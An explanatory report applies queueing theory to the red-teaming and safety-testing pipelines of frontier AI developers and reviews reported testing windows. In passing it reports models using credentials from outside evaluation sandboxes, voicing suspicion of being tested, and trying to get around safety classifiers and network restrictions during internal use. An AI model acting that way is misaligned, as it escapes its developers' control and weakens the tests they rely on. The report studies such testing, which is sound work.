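# Bottlenecks in frontier AI developers' red-teaming and safety evaluation

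## How a frontier developer tests a model before release

Frontier AI developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff and outside testers check the model for dangerous abilities, bad behaviour and weaknesses in its safeguards. When they find a problem, somebody has to confirm it, fix it and test the fix. This work requires specialists, computing power and time before the release date, all of which are limited. The slowest part of the work, called the bottleneck, determines how much of it the company finishes.

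Most public knowledge of the process comes from system cards, the long reports that developers publish alongside their models. Developers write these reports about their own products and often give few details of how they reached a result, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### Red-teaming, evaluation, safeguard testing and monitoring

Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model or its safeguards fail. The attackers may be people or other models, and they pursue whatever seems to be working. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, Anthropic asked biodefence experts to probe the model on scenarios involving bacteria and viruses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 reports that the experts found the model a real help with summarising literature and brainstorming, but much less reliable on novel problems. They also noticed that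 it offered plausible and implausible ideas with about the same confidence, which a fixed test with a single score could easily have missed.

A safety evaluation is a repeatable test of a dangerous capability, a harmful tendency or the strength of a safeguard. Because the tasks and scoring stay the same, testers can compare one model with the next. For example, Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model away from everything outside. A model could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. As Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. However, Mythos 5.2 and its sister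 model also voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Safeguard testing targets a model's protections rather than its abilities. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model with two sets of protections, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Fable's safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that screen requests and block the risky ones. A safeguard tester tries to get past these protections, using red-teaming, a fixed evaluation or both. A method that succeeds is called a jailbreak.

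Safeguards can also fail by blocking harmless work. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak and says it chose a temporarily wider safety margin while it works on the classifiers' false alarms. Developers need to test for both jailbreaks and false alarms, and a change that reduces one can make the other worse.

Monitoring means watching a model in real use rather than in staged situations. Before release, it covers company staff and pilot customers, since they are the only users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely trying to reach a service illegitimately. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and Anthropic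 interpreted them as attempts to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of the model's own. A test of a few hundred scenarios would probably miss behavior that rare.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's public set of commitments on catastrophic risk. The version that governed Opus 4.6 tied protections to capability thresholds. Anthropic released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard for deployment and security, after deciding that the model had crossed neither of two higher thresholds, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4. A model reaches CBRN-4, which concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, if it can substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. It reaches AI R&D-4 if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

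The testing began while the model was still in training. Developers save checkpoints, versions of a model at particular points in its training, and Anthropic tested several of them along with the final release candidate. Some had been through broad safety training, while others were "helpful-only" versions without it. Testers need the helpful-only versions because they learn little about whether a model knows the answer to a question about pathogens if it refuses to respond. Some checkpoints did best in biology and others in cybersecurity or autonomous work, so Anthropic took the highest score that any of them achieved.

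Expert red-teaming and uplift trials were too slow for this routine. In an uplift trial, researchers compare people who attempt a task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. Anthropic ran both kinds of test on a helpful-only version of an earlier checkpoint. It then compared that checkpoint's scores on automated tests with the released model's, and concluded that the two had comparable risk-relevant abilities. This shortcut is reasonable, but Anthropic reported that its automated biology tests for the higher threshold were largely saturated, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to be very informative. Two models could therefore both score very well on these tests and still differ on harder ones.

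Three teams (Bio, Cyber and the newly formed Takeoff Intel) evaluated the model for specific capabilities and summarised their results in a capability report. The Alignment Stress Testing team independently reviewed and criticised the report. Both the report and the criticism went to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the CEO. Evidence kept coming in during this time, and Anthropic consulted outside experts about the final results. Takeoff Intel then issued a final version of the report, the Alignment Stress Testing team commented on it, and the two officers made the decision.

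Most of the tests were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations. A low score shows that a model falls below a capability threshold, but a high score does not show that the model has crossed it. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the level at which the benchmark tasks could no longer settle whether it had crossed the AI R&D threshold, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering job with current or near-future tools, although some thought it could with sufficiently powerful scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work.

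The biology evidence was mixed as well. In a trial of creative biology, participants with the model performed about twice as well as the control group, but experts did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. In a trial on virology protocols, Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than its predecessor and still made errors that ruined the protocols. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CBRN-4 but admitted that the case was less clear than it would have liked.

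Employees who use a model every day know things about it that no benchmark measures, which is a reason to trust a decision like this. But 16 employees is a small number, and everyone with a formal role in the decision worked for the company that wanted to release the model. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) agreed with the release under ASL-3 but thought the process behind it was breaking down, and he worried that it would not reliably lead to the right decision for Opus 5. His distinction seems fair, because a company can reach a sound decision about one model by a method that will not work for much longer.

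As part of the assessment, Anthropic had also prepared a separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it published on 10 February, shortly after the model's launch. The company disclosed that, under time pressure, staff had used Opus 4.6 to debug its own evaluation software.

### What has changed since February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy that same month. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the new version puts less emphasis on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. The card for Opus 5 fits that description. Evaluations of each model now feed into both a system card, which is published with the model, and a Risk Report, which is published on its own schedule. The Risk Report covers all of Anthropic's models, the threats they might pose and the measures against those threats. Each system card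 has to explain how the new model changes the risk assessment in the latest Risk Report.

Two of the changes save scarce expert time. For a model that does not advance the frontier of capability, Anthropic may now leave out high-effort investigations such as uplift trials, on the grounds that they would be unlikely to change the assessment. When the protections for a threshold are already in place, the company may also discuss in less detail whether a model has crossed it. Both changes make each assessment rely more on earlier ones, so a mistake about one model can carry over to its successors.

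The overall assessment can also change between releases. In July, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5, the risk that the model itself pursues harmful aims, as "very low", but by September its rating had risen to "low". In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic linked the change to its greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Staff also use new models before customers do, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August has a section on review before internal deployment.

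Developers still rely heavily on expert judgement. For Mythos 5.2, released in November, scientists worked with the model on 16-hour tasks. In a scenario involving bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have completed the task in that time without the model. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz, who quotes these results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model stayed below the higher biology threshold. But he called such judgements "a function of vibes" and complained that outsiders could not tell what score would have crossed the threshold.

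### OpenAI's process

OpenAI's process is similar. Its undated *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a suite of "scalable evaluations" that each covered model goes through before deployment. These tests measure stand-ins for a dangerous capability, and OpenAI sets in advance the scores that suggest a model may have reached a higher risk tier. To check the results, the company also considers red-teaming by human experts, expert consultations and third-party evaluations, which it describes as resource-intensive. It bases its final judgement on all the evidence. OpenAI treats the abilities a model shows in a single attempt to bring them out as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools or techniques.

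The Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is too high, OpenAI commits to holding the model back until further protections reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI "may" ask for outside opinions but is not required to. For some risks, such as a model's use in influence operations, the company expects monitoring after release to do more good than evaluation beforehand.

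### Who does the work

Company staff run most of the tests. Anthropic also hires crowd workers through data platforms to compare answers, take part in safety evaluations and attack the models. For specialised subjects it needs people with rare knowledge, such as the biodefence experts. Other models do a growing share of the work. In one automated audit of Opus 4.6, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.5 conducted and scored about 2,400 investigations for each model compared.

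Independent organisations and governments also test some models. Apollo Research, Andon Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Opus 4.6. Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations of its own. It relies on the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which shares only high-level metrics and guidance because the details are sensitive. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, as outside testers of that model. METR (2026) studied whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research inside Anthropic. METR was unpaid and drafted its own summary, which Anthropic could review and edit before METR signed off on the final text.

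Few such testers exist. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Anthropic announced in September that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with employee-like access, though Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote its products.

### Finding, triage, fixing and retesting

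Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described the work to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixes and more testing before the release decision. Splitting that cycle into four steps is useful because the steps draw on different resources.

Finding means searching for failures by any of the methods above. The results, called findings, are possible failures that nobody has confirmed yet. In triage, people decide whether each finding is real, how serious it is and which to handle first. Fixing means diagnosing the cause and changing the model or its safeguards. Retesting checks that the change worked and did not break something else or bring back an old failure.

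A defect in Opus 4.6 shows how a finding moves through this process. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem and then wrote down another. In one case it repeatedly calculated that the area of a triangle was 24 but kept writing 48, with growing signs of distress. Anthropic treats the case mainly as a question about the model's welfare, but the investigation looks much like triage of any other fault. Staff traced the behaviour to an incorrect label in the training data, which had rewarded the model for answering 48. They saw no such distress in ordinary pilot use and did not expect it to arise often outside training. An obvious fix would be to correct the label and train again, but that would produce a new checkpoint, and testers would have to work out which earlier results still applied to it.

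The table shows what each step generally draws on, but the balance varies from case to case. For instance, a developer that changes a classifier may not need to retrain the main model.

| Step | People | Compute | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Red-teamers, subject experts, trial participants | Automated audits and repeated test runs | Recruitment and human trials; access for outside testers |
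| Triage | Specialists who read transcripts and judge severity | Runs that try to reproduce the failure | Waiting for the right expert; settling disagreements |
| Fixing | Researchers and engineers who find the cause | Retraining, or a smaller run for a classifier | The length of the training run |
| Retesting | Experts again, where automated tests are not enough | The test suite on a new checkpoint | Whatever remains before the release date |

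## What a bottleneck is and how to calculate its effect

Finding, triage, fixing and retesting happen in sequence. Engineers can fix only the failures that triage has confirmed, and testers can retest only the fixes that engineers have made, so one slow step can hold back all the others. Factories, hospitals and telephone exchanges have the same problem. It is studied in operations research, which uses mathematics to work out how an organisation can best run its work. Most of the field's basic results require no mathematics harder than division.

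### What counts as a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a step whose capacity limits the output of the whole workflow, and it is not always the step that handles the fewest items. A step's capacity is the largest number of items it can handle in a given time. Output here means the number of lasting fixes, which are fixes that have passed a retest. A step is a bottleneck if giving it slightly more capacity, with nothing else changed, would let the company complete more lasting fixes.

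By this test, neither a busy step nor the most expensive one is necessarily a bottleneck. Engineers who spend 90% of their time on fixes have little spare time, but they still keep up with the work that reaches them. An uplift trial could cost more than all other biology tests combined, but if its results arrive before anyone needs them, spending more on trials will not lead to more fixes.

A fixed delay lasts the same time however many items go through it. Suppose a new checkpoint takes a week to train, regardless of how many fixes it includes. The company can train ten fixes into the same checkpoint, so the delay makes each fix arrive later but doesn't change how many arrive each week. The delay reduces the number of fixes in the release only if the release date comes before some of them are ready.

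Capacity is also easy to overestimate. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a mathematical study of AI-assisted work, points out that the limit is often a small group, such as senior reviewers or the few specialists who handle difficult cases. It therefore measures capacity as the attention this group can give rather than as headcount. If only two of a company's 200 safety staff can judge whether an answer about virology is dangerous, those two could be the bottleneck.

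### A worked example

At a hypothetical company, red-teamers report 60 findings a week. The triage team can examine 40 of them and confirms 30% of those as real failures, or 12 a week. Engineers can attempt 15 fixes a week, and testers can retest 25. Ten percent of fixes fail the retest and go back to the engineers.

The failed fixes add rework to the engineers' load. About a tenth of attempts fail, so 12 confirmed failures a week need 12 first attempts, 1.2 second attempts, 0.12 third attempts and so on. The total is 12 / (1 − 0.1), or about 13.3 attempts a week. The engineers can manage 15, so all 12 failures eventually get a lasting fix. This assumes that second attempts are as likely to succeed as first ones, which may be optimistic, because failures that survive one fix are probably harder to fix.

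One can compare the steps by converting each step's capacity into the number of lasting fixes it would allow if no other step were a limit. On average, each lasting fix takes 3.33 findings, because only 30% of findings are real, and 1.11 attempts, because 10% of attempts fail.

| Step | Capacity (items a week) | Items needed per lasting fix | Lasting fixes it would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 60 | 3.33 | 18 |
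| Triage | 40 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Fixing | 15 | 1.11 | 13.5 |
| Retesting | 25 | 1.11 | 22.5 |

The lowest number in the last column is the output of the whole workflow. Triage is the bottleneck, so each week the company completes 12 lasting fixes and adds 20 unexamined findings to the backlog. The engineers are busy 89% of the time and might well complain that they are short-staffed, but hiring more of them would not increase the number of lasting fixes.

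Suppose the company doubles its red-teaming. Findings rise to 120 a week, but triage still examines only 40, so the output stays at 12 and the backlog of unexamined findings grows by 80 a week instead of 20. Doubling triage instead raises the output slightly, to 13.5. The triage team can then examine all 60 findings and confirm 18 failures. Nine in ten attempts at a fix succeed, so fixing 18 failures would take 20 attempts, but the engineers can make only 15. Fixing is now the bottleneck, and the backlog of confirmed failures grows by 4.5 a week. Raising triage capacity from 40 to 45 would have been enough to reach 13.5. Spending on triage beyond that only adds confirmed failures that the engineers have no time to fix.

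| Change | Lasting fixes a week | Weekly growth of triage backlog | Weekly growth of fixing backlog | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 0 | Triage |
| Double red-teaming | 12 | 80 | 0 | Triage |
| Double fixing | 12 | 20 | 0 | Triage |
| Double triage | 13.5 | 0 | 4.5 | Fixing |
| Double triage and fixing | 18 | 0 | 0 | Red-teaming |

The bottleneck can also move without any change in capacity. If 20% of fixes failed instead of 10%, the 12 confirmed failures would need exactly 15 attempts, the most the engineers can make. At a failure rate of 40%, output would fall to 9 a week and fixing would be the bottleneck.

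Rework also reduces the value of tools that speed up a step. Bartolucci and Vivo consider workers who let AI write a first draft and then check it. The tool saves labour only if checking the draft, plus the expected later work on errors the check missed, takes less time than doing the job by hand. In their illustration, a job takes an hour by hand. With AI, the draft takes no human time and checking it takes half an hour. But 15% of drafts contain an error that the check misses and that comes back as more work. This raises the average to 0.85 hours, so the tool saves 15% of the time rather than the half it seemed to save. In the invented company, the same saving would raise triage capacity from 40 findings a week to about 47. Fixing would then become the bottleneck, but the triage backlog would still grow by 13 a week.

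### Goldratt's five focusing steps

Eliyahu Goldratt built a management method, the theory of constraints, on this kind of reasoning. He introduced it in his 1984 novel *The Goal*. A constraint, in his sense, is whatever prevents an organisation from achieving more of its goal, and he held that every organisation has at least one but never more than a few. He recommended five steps:

1. Identify the constraint.
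2. Exploit it, which means getting as much out of it as possible without adding capacity.
3. Subordinate everything else to that decision.
4. Elevate the constraint by adding capacity.
5. If the constraint has moved, return to the first step, and do not let old habits become the new constraint.

In the invented company, exploiting triage might mean having somebody else remove duplicate reports before the specialists see them. Subordinating the other steps would mean that red-teamers stop trying to report as many findings as they can and spend more time making each report quick to check. Taken further, it would mean slowing other work to the pace of triage. The company would hire more triage staff only after that. This order makes sense because hiring specialists is slow and expensive, and the company needs to examine only five more findings a week before fixing becomes the bottleneck. Removing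 duplicates might provide that extra capacity in a few days.

Goldratt also wanted a small queue in front of the constraint so that it never runs out of work. Some backlog at triage is therefore healthy, but not one that grows by 20 a week. A constraint can also be a policy, such as a rule that two senior people must approve every finding. Such a rule may limit output as much as a staff shortage, and changing it costs far less than hiring.

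The method suits an organisation whose constraint stays in one place long enough for managers to address it. It also requires a goal that they can measure by counting similar items. Safety testing may not meet either condition, since a testing window may last only a few weeks and one failure can matter more than a hundred others.

Hospitals are a closer comparison than factories, because their scarce resource is usually skilled people. Little (2011), in *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary*, describes the work of Mark Harris, a doctor who designed staff schedules for a company that ran more than 500 emergency departments. When a department has too few nurses, patients wait for nurses while any extra doctors stand idle. Some of the doctors try to help by doing nurses' work, which Harris found could cause confusion and make the problem worse. The same could happen at an AI developer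 that moves its red-teamers into triage during a busy week.

### Little's law

The worked example gives the number of fixes a week, but not how long each failure has to wait. Little's law, L = λW, connects the two. Here L is the average number of items in a system, λ is their average arrival rate, and W is the average time each one spends there. If 12 confirmed failures arrive each week and each takes three weeks to receive a lasting fix, an average of 36 failures will be open. Anyone who knows two of the numbers can calculate the third, which is useful because open failures are easy to count, whereas measuring lead times requires somebody to record when each failure was reported and when its fix passed a retest.

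The law holds because every item in a queue adds to the total waiting time for as long as it is there. Adding up the waiting hours by item therefore gives the same total as adding them up by date.

*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proves the law for long-run averages. The proof requires all three averages to be finite and the system to be in a steady state, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change over time. It also requires a technical condition on arrivals, which ensures that one long history of the queue is typical of all the others. The law holds for any order of service, number of servers or distribution of service times. But it applies only to items that join the queue, so if a team lead discards half the findings before triage begins, λ should not include them.

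A backlog that grows by 20 a week is not in a steady state. Little's 2011 paper proves that Little's law still holds exactly over any limited period, provided that the arrivals include whatever was in the system at the start, but the average wait it gives can mislead. In the invented company, the triage backlog grows from zero to 200 over ten weeks, so it averages 100. With 60 arrivals a week, the average wait is 100/60, or about 1.7 weeks. Yet a finding reported at the end of the tenth week joins a queue of 200, and at 40 a week the team will need five weeks to reach it. The average is low because it includes only the waiting up to that point, when 200 findings are still in the queue.

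Little wrote that the law puts its users "in the measurement business, not the forecasting business". To predict what will happen to waiting times if, say, the company takes on more work with the same staff, they need a model of the queue itself.

### Utilisation and waiting time

The simplest such model is the M/M/1 queue, which grew out of Agner Krarup Erlang's early twentieth-century work on calls at the Copenhagen telephone exchange. One server handles items one at a time, and the queue can grow to any length. Items arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate (a Poisson process). Service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. If items arrive at an average rate λ and the server can handle them at an average rate μ, each item spends an average time of 1/(μ − λ) waiting and being served. This formula holds only when λ is smaller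 than μ. Otherwise the queue grows without limit, as it does at triage in the worked example.

If a fixing team can handle 15 jobs a week, then at 80% utilisation it receives 12 a week, and each job spends 1/(15 − 12), or a third of a week, in the system. At 95% utilisation it receives 14.25 a week, and each job spends 1/(15 − 14.25), or one and a third weeks. The work has risen by less than a fifth, but each job takes four times as long because the team's spare capacity has shrunk to a quarter of what it was, from 20% to 5%.

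This means that a small amount of rework can add a lot of delay. If every fix worked, the engineers in the worked example would receive 12 jobs a week, and each would take a third of a week. If 10% of fixes fail, they receive 13.3 jobs a week, and each takes 0.6 weeks. Some failures are sent to the engineers more than once, so the average failure spends two thirds of a week with them in total. Rework has increased the engineers' load by 11% and doubled the time a failure spends with them.

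Real work is less regular than the M/M/1 queue. Findings tend to arrive in bursts, for instance when red-teamers get a new checkpoint, and one finding may take ten minutes to check while another takes days. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that allows for this:

average wait ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2 × average service time

The wait excludes the item's own service time. ρ is utilisation, cₐ measures how irregular the gaps between arrivals are, and cₛ measures how irregular the service times are. Both cₐ and cₛ are a standard deviation divided by an average, and both equal 1 in the M/M/1 queue. The review *Diffusion approximation for stationary analysis of queues and their networks* (2014) credits Kingman with the first result of this kind, which required only the averages and variances of the arrival gaps and service times. Like M/M/1, the approximation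 describes a single server in a steady state. It is intended for heavy traffic, which Kingman's *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* (1962) defined as utilisation below 1 but very near it.

At 80% utilisation, the average wait in an M/M/1 queue is four service times. If arrivals and service times are both twice as irregular, so that each squared coefficient of variation is 4, the wait becomes 16 service times. An M/M/1 queue would reach that wait only at about 94% utilisation. A manager who looked only at utilisation would therefore be unable to explain the delay.

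Irregular job lengths can even cancel the benefit of faster work. In Bartolucci and Vivo's illustration, AI-assisted jobs took 0.85 hours on average instead of an hour, but their lengths varied much more because occasional errors added a lot of time. When fewer than about 0.76 jobs arrived per hour, jobs waited longer with AI than without it. Above that rate, workers without AI were so close to their limit that the time saved outweighed the irregularity. These results come from a formula with numbers the two researchers chose, so they show that the effect is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is.

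The formulas above assume a single server, but a triage team usually has several people. If two experts share a queue, can each take any finding and are each busy 80% of the time, a finding spends about 2.8 service times in the system, compared with 5 for one expert who is equally busy. But a cybersecurity specialist usually cannot take over a finding about pathogens. Each specialism then has its own queue, served by few people, so the single-server formulas are more accurate than the size of the team suggests.

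A safety team that tries to keep every specialist fully occupied should expect long queues, so it helps to leave some slack. Harris, the emergency doctor, starts from the minimum number of staff. If ten patients arrive an hour and a doctor can treat 2.5 an hour, the minimum is four doctors. He then recommends 10% to 20% more than the minimum, even though some staff will sometimes have nothing to do.

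### Amdahl's law

The bottleneck calculation concerns the number of fixes a week. A developer with a release date also cares how long a single fix-and-retrain cycle takes from start to finish, and a different rule applies to that time.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, was arguing against people who expected huge gains from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) estimated that about 40% of the instructions in a typical program went on managing data, which the machine had to do in sequence. Extra processors would not help with that part. He concluded that faster parallel processing was a waste of effort unless sequential processing improved by nearly as much. His paper contains no equations, but the usual form of Amdahl's law is

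speedup = 1 / (s + p/N)

where s is the share of the original time that nobody can shorten, p is the remaining share, and N is the number of times faster that the remaining part becomes.

Suppose one cycle takes ten days, six for automated tests and four for people to read the results and decide what to do. Ten times as much computing power could cut the tests to 0.6 days and the cycle to 4.6 days, making it about 2.2 times as fast. With unlimited computing power, the cycle would still take four days, making it only 2.5 times as fast.

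Amdahl's law applies when the parts of a job run one after another and the job stays the same size. Critics objected in the 1980s that people with faster machines usually take on larger problems. A developer might likewise keep the ten-day cycle and run ten times as many tests. That objection has some force, but more tests produce more results for people to read, so the four days would probably grow.

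The two calculations can identify different steps. A week-long training run that can include any number of fixes does not reduce weekly output, but it may be the largest part of the lead time. The developer should worry more about the bottleneck early in a long testing window and more about how long one cycle takes near the end.

### Where the factory comparison breaks down

Unlike a factory's orders, which come from customers, red-teaming findings appear only if somebody searches for them. The invented company could clear its triage backlog by pausing red-teaming for a few weeks, but that would not make its model safer. Operations research partly addresses this problem. As Little notes, factory managers often choose when to release work to the factory floor to meet an output target, so a mathematical model can treat the arrival rate as a decision.

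A queueing model can also account for searches that become less productive. In the worked example, the share of findings that were real stayed at 30% after the company doubled its red-teaming. If the extra reports were mostly duplicates and the share fell to 20%, triage would confirm only eight failures a week, and the extra searching would have led to fewer fixes. No queueing formula can estimate how many failures remain undiscovered, so a short queue could mean either that the AI model has few failures or that the search was poor.

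The steady-state formulas describe a queue that continues indefinitely, but testing ends at the release date. Over ten weeks, the invented company would receive 600 findings, examine 400 and complete about 120 lasting fixes, ignoring the time needed to get started. It would release its model with 200 findings unexamined, of which about 60 would be real failures. If each fix also took three weeks to go through the process, fixes for failures confirmed in the last three weeks would miss the deadline. The total would drop by 36, to about 84, even though the delay doesn't affect steady-state weekly output.

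Doubling triage looks more attractive in this setting than before. The company would examine all 600 findings, confirm 180 failures and fix about 135 of them, only 15 more than with the original team. But it would also know about the remaining 45, so its executives could weigh them in the release decision and its engineers could try to block the worst ones with a classifier. Counting only lasting fixes would leave out this benefit.

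Queueing theorists model such cutoffs as abandonment, in which items leave the queue before being served. *Operational Research* (2023), a review of the field, cites 1999 work by Mandelbaum and colleagues on queues in which the load changes over time and customers who give up may try again later. Unfixed failures can also return, as user complaints or public jailbreaks. But an unfixed failure stays in the released model, whereas a customer who hangs up takes the problem away. If the developer stops counting at release, its process will look more efficient than it is. Bartolucci and Vivo give the same warning about companies that pass their errors on to customers or other teams. The release date may also move, as OpenAI's commitment to hold back risky models allows, and abandonment models can't predict when a backlog would be bad enough to cause a delay.

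The worked example also counts all failures equally, although their severity varies enormously. A total of twelve fixes a week is not very meaningful if eleven are for clumsy refusals and one is for a usable pathogen recipe. An extension of Little's law, H = λG, accounts for severity by weighting each item. G is the average weighted delay per item, and H is the average total weight of the queue. Suppose each week's eleven minor failures have a weight of 1 each and the severe one has a weight of 100. If all twelve wait three weeks, an average of 36 failures are open and the weighted backlog is 333. If the engineers take the severe failure first, so that it waits half a week and the others wait slightly longer, an average of 36 failures are still open but the weighted backlog falls to about 86.

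Extra red-teaming can also be useful when fixes are weighted by the harm they prevent. With 120 reports to choose from instead of 60, the triage team could review the 40 that look most serious. The company would still complete about 12 fixes a week, but they might prevent far more harm.

Someone still has to choose the weights, though, and nobody can be sure which finding deserves the weight of 100 until it has been triaged. Adding up weights also treats a hundred trivial failures as equal to one severe failure, when the severe one alone might be a good reason not to release the model. Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge, as a limit of their own model, that attackers look for the failures reviewers are least likely to check. The failures that remain after testing may therefore do more damage than an average would suggest.

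Engineers also do not always fix failures one at a time. A single retraining run can address every failure that staff have confirmed before it starts. This is batch service, in which a server takes a whole group at once, as a bus does. Suppose each run takes two weeks and starts as soon as the last one ends. A failure confirmed at a random moment waits an average of one week for the next run to start and two more for it to finish. The average lead time is three weeks, whether the run addresses five failures or fifty. The fixing stage then adds a constant delay instead of being limited to 15 failures a week.

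Changes to a model affect one another. Training that removes one failure can bring back an old one or create a new one. If every four lasting fixes created one new failure, the company's 12 fixes a week would reduce the number of failures by only nine. This rate is easy to add to the calculation but hard to estimate, because new failures are counted only when somebody finds them. These interactions also change the retesting load, because each new checkpoint needs a regression test, which repeats earlier attacks to check whether old failures have returned. The length of that test depends on all the failures found so far and hardly at all on how many the latest training run was meant to fix.

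The basic formulas treat capacity as constant, but it can change as the queue grows. Little describes a load test in which a server slowed down gradually and then failed at about 18 requests a second. He attributes the failure to the processing needed to keep track of its queue. People can also respond to a growing queue by checking less. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines a draft only if the probability of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where K is the cost of an error that escapes, κ is the reviewer's skill at catching errors, and θ is the cost of making everything else in the queue wait. As the queue grows, θ rises and so does the threshold. In one of their illustrations, the threshold rose from about 11% to 33% as risky drafts became more common, so reviewers skipped drafts they would previously have examined.

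Queueing models can include this by letting the speed and quality of service depend on the length of the queue, but somebody would first have to measure how safety staff behave under pressure. Bartolucci and Vivo derived their result mathematically, without data from real reviewers. If a triage team goes from 40 findings a week to 50 just before a release, it may have become better at its job or be reading less carefully, and the throughput figure is the same either way.

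## How much time and access testers get

The invented company in the worked example had ten weeks to test its model, but outside testers of real models have sometimes had less than a week. The testing window is the time between testers' first access to a model and the release decision. A short window limits their work even when they have enough staff and computing power. Some tests depend on the results of earlier ones, and extra experts do little to shorten that wait.

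*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a paper from before February 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out three tiers of testing. The institute's testers move to slower, more intensive tests when a quick tier gives worrying or surprising results.

| Tier | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests | A few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report |
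| Standard | Attempts to draw out the model's full abilities, new attacks, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes an uplift trial | Several weeks |

A model that caused concern at every tier would need at least about a month of testing. Testers with one week could run the automated tests and learn that the model needed closer study, but they would not have time to do it. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, so these times reflect what it hoped to do.

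Testers can also do more in the same amount of time if they can see more of the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word, and may let testers train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives testers all the internals.

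Deeper access can partly make up for a lack of time. For instance, testers who can see the probabilities a model assigns to its possible outputs can estimate its performance from fewer attempts. But testers with black-box access would struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, however long they had. Testers with only a few days could not make much use of detailed documents about how the company trained the model.

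### The Financial Times report on OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to evaluate its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). People involved described less thorough tests and too few resources, and sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that one current tester called the change "reckless".

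The contrast may be slightly exaggerated. Windows Central says the GPT-4 period was "up to" six months, so the comparison could be between one model's longest window and another's typical window. The same article cites a person familiar with the GPT-4 tests, who said that they revealed dangerous capabilities two months in. A window of a few days would have missed these capabilities if they took that long because they were hard to find, but if testers had just tested other things first, they might have found them sooner with a better plan.

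The report also started a dispute about checkpoints. A former technical employee said it was bad practice to test a checkpoint instead of the model the public would get. OpenAI answered that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Running the same tests on both versions could settle this. Anthropic did something similar with Claude Opus 4.6, although its automated biology tests were too easy for the comparison to be very informative.

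Another complaint was about missing tests. OpenAI had committed to giving models extra training on specialised data to test how much they could help with, for example, a biological weapon. The Financial Times reported that the company had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini gave such a result for GPT-4o but none for newer models.

OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about testing time, since a computer can run a fixed set of questions overnight, but it doesn't explain why the company left out the extra training. OpenAI said that no standard required that training, and that the company followed best practice and documented its methods openly.

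### Days of access in 2026

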